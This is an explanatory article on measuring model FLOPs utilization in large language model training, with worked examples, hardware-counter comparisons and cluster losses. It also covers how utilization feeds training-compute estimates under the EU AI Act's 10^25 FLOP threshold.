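- **Attention to later tokens.** Most language models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes about half of the comparisons unnecessary. MaxText used to count all of them and now counts half.
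- **Attention as a whole.** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out and uses 6N alone. In that model's pretraining, tokens attended only to tokens in the same document, so attention was only about 2% of the total.

Whether attention to later tokens is counted can affect MFU noticeably even at moderate sequence lengths. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion FLOPs per token for an 8-billion-parameter model with sequences of 8,192 tokens, including 12.9 billion for attention. Leaving out later tokens would halve the attention part and reduce the total by 11%, so a run with an MFU of 45% would drop to 40% at the same speed. For sequences of 128,000 tokens, MaxText estimates that attention may be around 90% of all FLOPs, so counting later tokens gives nearly twice the MFU of leaving them out.

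### A worked example

Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. The model had 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads of dimension 128. Each iteration processed 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a total of 131,072 tokens.

Each token takes 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 trillion FLOPs for the parameters and 12 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2,048 = 0.03 trillion for attention. An iteration of 131,072 tokens therefore takes about 1.41 × 10^17 model FLOPs. The iteration took 13.75 seconds, so the run achieved 10.3 petaFLOP/s. The 64 chips had a combined peak of 64 × 312 teraFLOP/s, or 20.0 petaFLOP/s, so MFU was 51.4%.

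This run used selective recomputation, a method the paper introduced. The method recalculates only the part of the attention step that takes up a lot of memory but needs few operations. For this model, it cut activation memory by 70% and added only 2.7% to the FLOPs, so HFU was 52.8%, slightly higher than MFU.

The same iteration took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation and without another of the paper's memory-saving techniques. The paper doesn't give utilization figures for that version, but they can be calculated from this time if full recomputation adds one forward pass.

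| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | 18.13 s | 13.75 s |
| Model FLOPs | 1.41 × 10^17 | 1.41 × 10^17 |
| Hardware FLOPs | 1.88 × 10^17 | 1.45 × 10^17 |
| MFU | 39% | 51.4% |
| HFU | 52% | 52.8% |

The selective version was 32% faster, and MFU rose by the same proportion, but HFU hardly changed. Judging by HFU alone, the new method would have seemed to make almost no difference.

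The example also illustrates the common rule of thumb that MFU is three quarters of HFU under full recomputation. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a normal step takes three forward passes' worth of work. Full recomputation adds a fourth forward pass, which counts towards HFU but not MFU. Google therefore multiplied older results from NVIDIA's Megatron software, which had included recomputation, by 0.75 to convert them to MFU.

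The rule is safe only if a developer is known to have used full recomputation. PaLM's MFU was 80% of its HFU, which suggests that its chips repeated about three quarters of a forward pass. With selective recomputation, MFU is 97% of HFU in the table.

The rule also applies to operations, and the increase in time can differ. Repeating the forward pass should make a step 33% longer, but Korthikanti and colleagues measured 39% for one layer of a smaller model. Tao and colleagues measured about 27% on four B300 GPUs, with a 25% cut in peak memory. Developers accept the slowdown when a model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory.

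### Which peak rating to divide by

The A100 run used 16-bit arithmetic, so 312 teraFLOP/s was the obvious peak to divide by. The choice is less obvious for runs in FP8 or FP4. Enskat and Wiesner use the peak for the format in use, while other developers always use the BF16 peak.

Tao and colleagues do the latter. They trained their 1.2-trillion-parameter model partly in FP8 and measured 858 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Dividing by the B300's dense BF16 rating of 2,250 gives the MFU of 38.1%, and they warn that this isn't utilization of the FP8 peak. If every multiplication had run in FP8, at twice the BF16 rate, the correct peak would have been 4,500 and the MFU 19%. Some of the work ran in BF16, so an MFU that accounted for the mix would be between 19% and 38.1%.

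Calculating MFU against a fixed BF16 peak makes speeds easy to compare, because a higher MFU on a given chip and model always means faster training. But MFU then no longer shows how much of the hardware's capacity is unused. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses the BF16 peak for FP4 training and notes that the resulting MFU can exceed 100%.

The alternative is to calculate a peak for the mix of formats. Pedersen and colleagues did this for an NVIDIA training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that combined BF16, FP8 and FP4. Their formula divides the total FLOPs by the shortest time in which the chip could do them:

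effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ sum of (FLOPs in each format ÷ peak for that format)

Suppose a chip does half of its FLOPs in BF16, at 2,500 teraFLOP/s, and half in FP4, at 10,000. The effective peak is 1 ÷ (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/10,000), or 4,000 teraFLOP/s. The simple average of the two ratings, 6,250, would be too high because the chip spends most of its time on the slower half.

During debugging, the engineers on that run sometimes switched everything to BF16. Operations per second stayed about the same, but MFU went up because the BF16 peak is lower than the mixed one. With the illustrative peaks above, a GPU that sustained 1,000 teraFLOP/s would go from 25% to 40%. The higher MFU meant that the run had been getting little extra speed from the narrower formats, not that training was faster in BF16.

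Under either convention, using a sparse rating that is twice the dense one would halve the MFU. Mixture-of-experts models are often called "sparse" too, but the sparse rating doesn't apply because, as Tao and colleagues note, choosing a few experts for each token doesn't create the 2:4 pattern of zeros in those experts' weights.

### Miscounted FLOPs and hardware counters

MFU also depends on having the right FLOPs formula for each model. Pedersen and colleagues checked how often these formulas are wrong by comparing reported MFU with readings from counters built into the chips. They used the readings to calculate overall FLOP utilization (OFU), which is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were active, multiplied by the actual clock speed as a fraction of the maximum.

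The comparison covered 608 training jobs that one of NVIDIA's research groups ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. Mean MFU and mean OFU were nearly identical, at 25.1% and 25.0%. But on individual jobs the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53.

Some of the largest differences came from two errors in how the Megatron software counted FLOPs. One affected a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that compressed its activations from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending them to the experts. The software counted FLOPs as if the experts processed all 2,048 numbers, which overstated the total about threefold. One such job, on 288 GPUs, reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient on the system. The counters showed 25.58%, and the corrected MFU was 18.45%.

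The other error affected models that mix several kinds of layer. The software counted every layer as if it had ordinary attention and a dense feed-forward part, and reported an MFU of 24.51% when the counters showed 15.56%. After a fix, the MFU reported for a similar model was within a percentage point of the counters' figure.

Leaving out the 82 jobs with these errors raised the correlation to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract. About one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than 10 percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong FLOPs formulas, but they explain only the two errors in detail, so the evidence for the other jobs is weaker.

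They describe a third case as a miscount, but it probably wasn't one. The software calculated an MFU of 26% for an image and video generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs, while the counters showed 34%. The model used full recomputation, which the software's formula left out. Including it raised the figure to 33%, close to the counters. By the standard definition, though, 26% was the MFU, and the "corrected" 33% is an HFU. The gap was about what the three-quarters rule predicts.

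Even with a correct formula, MFU depends on a judgement about which networks to count as part of the model. *Innata-0* (2026) reports two MFUs for the same video-training run: 25.28% counting only the transformer being trained, and 31.04% also counting a separate network that compresses the video first and isn't trained during the run. Both figures exclude recomputation, and either is reasonable as long as the reader knows which one it is.

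Hardware counters avoid these problems because they need no formula. They also cover every job, whereas only about a fifth of the workloads on NVIDIA's internal clusters reported an MFU. Engineers looking into low OFU on a robotics model found a debugging setting that someone had left on by mistake. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

But counters can't replace MFU, because they count wasted work along with useful work. They include recomputation, which makes OFU closer to HFU, and padding. The matrix unit works on blocks of a fixed size, so software fills incomplete blocks with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Padding added 2–3% to the operations on average for large, well-aligned matrices, but could add more than 50% for small ones. Counters are therefore best used to check reported MFU. If it is far above OFU, the FLOPs formula is probably wrong, and if it is far below,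 recomputation or padding may be the reason.

### The "GPU utilization" in monitoring tools

The GPU utilization percentage shown by monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi is a different measure. It is the share of time the GPU is running any program, however little arithmetic the program does, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can still show 100%.

Enskat and Wiesner measured MFU and GPU utilization on six GPUs while training small models with batches of 1 to 128 sequences. With one sequence at a time, MFU was around 1%, but GPU utilization on the NVIDIA chips was already 40–55%. With 128 sequences, MFU reached 28–44%, depending on the chip, while GPU utilization had levelled off near 90% at much smaller batch sizes. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilization was 100% at every batch size, because AMD's counter records only whether the chip is active. GPU utilization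 is useful for finding idle chips, but a data centre that reports 95% GPU utilization could have almost any MFU.

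## What training runs achieve, and what that means for compute estimates

Most training runs with a published MFU achieve less than half of their chips' peak rating. Part of the shortfall occurs inside each chip, and the rest comes from making thousands of chips work together for weeks.

### Losses inside one chip

The peak formula assumes the maximum clock speed, but large multiplications draw so much power that the chip slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. Pedersen and colleagues ran a continuous BF16 multiplication on an H100 and sampled the clock a thousand times per second. The clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with a rated maximum of 1,830 MHz. At that average, the chip can reach at most 74% of its peak, or about 731 teraFLOP/s, even if its matrix units never wait for data. The clock may run faster in real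 training, where the matrix units pause more often.

The GB200 also fell well short of its peak rating, with hardware counters showing only about 55% utilization during 50 minutes of continuous FP16 multiplication. That figure reflects both the slower clock and the cycles in which the matrix units were idle.

Padding, which fills incomplete blocks, or "tiles", of a matrix with zeros, adds less overhead. With tiles of 256 rows, a matrix with 4,100 rows needs 17 tiles, or 4,352 rows, which is 6% more work. Newer software also groups tiles into clusters. If each cluster holds two tiles, the matrix needs an 18th tile and the extra work rises to 12%. For large, well-aligned matrices, the overhead averages 2–3%, and Pedersen and colleagues measured a maximum of about 9%. For large matrices with other dimensions, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%.

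Narrower formats also deliver less than their rated speedup. On a GB200, with TF32 as the baseline, the measured gains for large matrices were:

| Format | Rated speedup over TF32 | Measured speedup | Share of rated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 | 89% |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 | 82% |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 | 76% |

One reason is that the chip has to load and apply the scale factors that FP8 and FP4 need. A typical NVFP4 tile needs four times as many blocks of scale factors as an FP8 tile. The gap narrows as matrices get larger.

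These speedups are for multiplication alone. In the Puro-2B experiments, only 72% of the computation ran in FP8. If that part runs 1.84 times as fast as in BF16 (3.27 ÷ 1.78) and the rest runs at the same speed, the whole computation runs about 1.5 times as fast.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline bound

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from memory. The roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare chips, expresses this as an upper limit:

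achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × FLOPs per byte)

"FLOPs per byte" is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. To keep a chip fully busy, a program needs at least as many FLOPs per byte as the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a tool for modelling AI infrastructure. A BF16 program on the H100 therefore needs 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295, FLOPs per byte.

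Large matrix multiplications exceed this. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOPs. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in BF16, so the program does n/3 FLOPs per byte. That is about 2,700 FLOPs per byte for matrices with 8,192 rows, and the break-even point is about 890 rows.

When an H100 generates text for one user, it does two operations for each 2-byte BF16 weight it reads from memory, or 1 FLOP per byte. Its memory bandwidth therefore limits it to 3.35 teraFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Serving about 295 users together would in principle remove the limit imposed by reading the weights.

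Attention doesn't benefit in the same way, because each conversation has its own key-value cache. This cache stores results for all of the conversation's earlier tokens, and the model has to reread it along with the weights. Patel and Singh calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 140 gigabytes of weights and needs a 42.9-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token conversation. With four such conversations, the chips have to read more cache than weights.

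Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so its large matrix multiplications do enough FLOPs per byte moved that memory bandwidth doesn't limit them. It does limit the small steps in between. Adding two BF16 matrices, for example, takes one FLOP for every 6 bytes moved, which holds an H100 to about 0.6 teraFLOP/s. These steps account for very few of the FLOPs but a much larger share of the time. Developers reduce that time by fusing several steps into one program, so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

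### Losses across a cluster

GPUs that process different parts of the data must add up their gradients before each update of the model. Janapa Reddi gives the time this takes with a common method in which the GPUs pass data around a ring:

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × data ÷ link speed + 2 × (N − 1) × delay per message

When many GPUs add up their gradients, each one sends data equal to almost twice the size of the gradients. The company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 GPUs, whose links carry about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction within a rack but only 50 between racks. Ignoring delays, adding up 10 gigabytes of gradients takes about 0.02 seconds at the within-rack speed and 0.4 seconds at the between-rack speed.

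Developers try to hide communication time by having the chips communicate while they compute, but the two tasks compete for the same hardware. In Beam's pretraining, one normalization program occupied so many processor blocks that the communication software had too few left. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Tao and colleagues found that overlapping the two tasks can slow computation by more than the communication time it hides.

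Chips also wait for each other when developers split a model's layers into pipeline stages on different GPUs. The second stage can't start until the first has finished a small batch, and the first stage sits idle while the last batches pass through the others. If every stage takes equally long, the idle share of time in the simplest schedule is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), where p is the number of stages and m is the number of small batches per step. With 8 stages, the idle share is 47% for 8 batches and 18% for 32. More complex schedules reduce it further.

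Failures also interrupt training runs. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. In the remaining 20.2 days, the run recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. This is a low rate for 6,144 GPUs, equivalent to one interruption per GPU every 3.3 years.

The median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. Training then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal MFU. In 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering.

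Reflection reports these losses in two figures, MFU and goodput. MFU was 21% in steady operation and 18% averaged over all executed steps, including the slow periods after restarts. Neither MFU value accounts for time when no training took place or steps that the engineers had to repeat. Goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that contributed to the final model, accounts for those losses and was 77%. The run therefore used about 14% (18% × 77%) of its chips' peak over the 21.9 days. Goodput rose to 92.3% in the last fifth of the steps, after the engineers relaunched the run with fixes.

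### Reported MFU since 2020

Prominent developers now publish little about their training, so the recent figures below come from a few unusually open reports.

| Date | Run | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 21% |
| 2021 | Gopher | 32% |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM, 6,144 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| 2022 | Korthikanti and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model, 64 A100s | 51% |
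| 2025 | Mean of 608 jobs by an NVIDIA research group, H100s | 25% |
| 2026 | Innata-0, video transformer only | 25% |
| May 2026 | Mean across NVIDIA's internal clusters | about 20% |
| October 2026 | Tao and colleagues' 1.2-trillion-parameter model, 512 B300s | 38% |
| November 2026 | Beam, pretraining, steady | 21% |
| November 2026 | Beam, pretraining, all executed steps | 18% |
| November 2026 | Beam, later training on 32,000-token sequences | 13.7% |
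| November 2026 | Beam, later training on 512,000-token sequences | 7.7% |

MFU has not risen steadily since 2020. Pedersen and colleagues say 35–50% is considered healthy, but their company's clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. That average can only cover the roughly one-fifth of workloads with a reported MFU.

Beam's 7.7% is low partly because Reflection's formula leaves out attention. Attention takes a growing share of the FLOPs as sequences get longer, so the figure understates the chips' useful work on the longest sequences.

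### Why MFU can fall while training gets cheaper

MFU measures the share of a chip's peak throughput that a run uses, so a run with lower MFU can still do more work per second on a faster chip. Korthikanti and colleagues' run reached 51.4% of an A100's 312 teraFLOP/s, or 160 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Beam's run held steady at 21% of a GB300's 2,250 teraFLOP/s, or about 470 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Each GB300 therefore did about 2.9 times as much useful work per second as each A100, and Beam's training cost less per FLOP if a GB300's hourly price was less than 2.9 times an A100's.

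New chips tend to lower MFU because arithmetic speeds up more than the rest of the system. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, with 6 seconds of arithmetic and 4 of communication and other waiting, and MFU is 40%. A chip with 2.5 times the peak FLOP/s cuts the arithmetic to 2.4 seconds. If the waiting time doesn't change, the step takes 6.4 seconds. Training is 56% faster, but MFU drops to 25%.

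Mixture-of-experts models lower MFU for a different reason. They do little arithmetic per token, but Tao and colleagues point out that storing weights, synchronizing gradients and updating parameters still depend on the total number of parameters. In their early tests, adding experts made training slower even though the useful work per token hardly changed. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, can also overload some GPUs, leaving others idle.

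These models can still be the better choice. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. At an MFU of 21%, it takes as much GPU time per token as a dense model with 50 billion parameters at an MFU of 45%. Beam's design therefore saves money if the model is better than a 50-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same data.

### From chips to training compute

Outsiders often know roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long. They can then estimate the training compute, which is the total number of operations in the run:

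training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Take 5,000 H100s running for 60 days. That is 5,000 × 5.184 million seconds, or 2.59 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips could do at most 2.56 × 10^25 FLOPs. The estimate then depends on the utilization and on using the right peak rating:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 40% utilization | 1.03 × 10^25 |
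| 20% utilization | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 40% utilization, sparse rating by mistake | 2.05 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilization for only 77% of the time | 7.9 × 10^24 |

The differences matter because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The run in this example crosses the threshold at 39% utilization, which is well within the range of published figures.

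Beam shows how large the error can be for a real model. An outsider who knew that pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and assumed 40% utilization, would calculate 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs. Reflection's own MFU and goodput give 3.6 × 10^24, about a third as much.

### The European Commission's method

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call the formula above the "hardware-based approach" and write it as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

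The Commission lists "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the operations that developers need not count, so the right utilization figure is MFU, not HFU. For a run with full recomputation and an MFU of 40%, HFU would be about 53%, and using it in the example above would give 1.37 × 10^25. However, the guidelines describe U only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", and monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is active. A developer who entered 95% from such a tool would get 2.4 × 10^25.

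Operations count equally in every number format, so a developer who switches from BF16 to FP4 can train faster but gets no closer to the threshold for the same model and data. The US export rules, by contrast, multiply a chip's speed by the bit length. H and U in the formula must still match, so an MFU calculated against the BF16 peak must go with the BF16 rating, even if much of the run used FP8. The guidelines don't state this or mention sparse ratings, but one of their examples uses 989 teraFLOP/s for the H100, which is the dense BF16 figure.

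Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. For the 5,000-GPU run, a reported 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP would be consistent with a true utilization between 28% and 52%. Outsiders usually can't estimate utilization that precisely, though a developer can easily measure its own.

The Commission wants developers to count toward the threshold, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic data that they later discard. This could decide Beam's status, because after pretraining, Reflection used roughly 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. If that work counts in full, the total would reach 10^25 at an average utilization of about 12%. Reflection's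 table of MFUs doesn't cover this stage, and around 80% of the GPUs were generating text, which uses little of a chip's peak FLOP/s.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can amend them at any time, though the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the original version of July 18, 2025. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, so developers should check the guidelines against the current law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

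### Counting from the architecture

The Commission also accepts an "architecture-based approach", which needs no chip data. Developers multiply the number of forward and backward passes by the operations in each. For large dense language models, the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

For Beam, 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, within 9% of the hardware-based result of 3.6 × 10^24. But the guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, which works only for dense models. With Beam's total of 501 billion, the formula would give 7.2 × 10^25, seven times the threshold.

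The formula also omits attention. A footnote in the guidelines allows this if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. Almost every language model meets that condition, so it doesn't show when attention can be ignored. Attention's share of the FLOPs depends on how long the input is compared with the width of the model's layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section, attention made up 13% of the FLOPs at only 8,192 tokens, or 22% if the count included attention to later tokens.

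For developers, the two methods are not fully independent. Calculating MFU already requires a count of FLOPs from the architecture, so multiplying MFU by the chips' peak and the training time largely returns the same count. The hardware-based method provides a check only if utilization is measured separately, such as with the chips' counters. It is most useful to outsiders who don't know the size of a model or its training data, and for stages such as reinforcement learning, where 6PD doesn't cover all the work.

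*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods to verify what developers declare. In one of the Commission's own examples, "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. By the 6PD formula, a model of that size would have needed 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The highest number for any other language model on the Commission's list is 36 trillion, which would put Model H's utilization at only 16%. Either 50% was far too high, or the GPU hours included work that the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to produce training targets.
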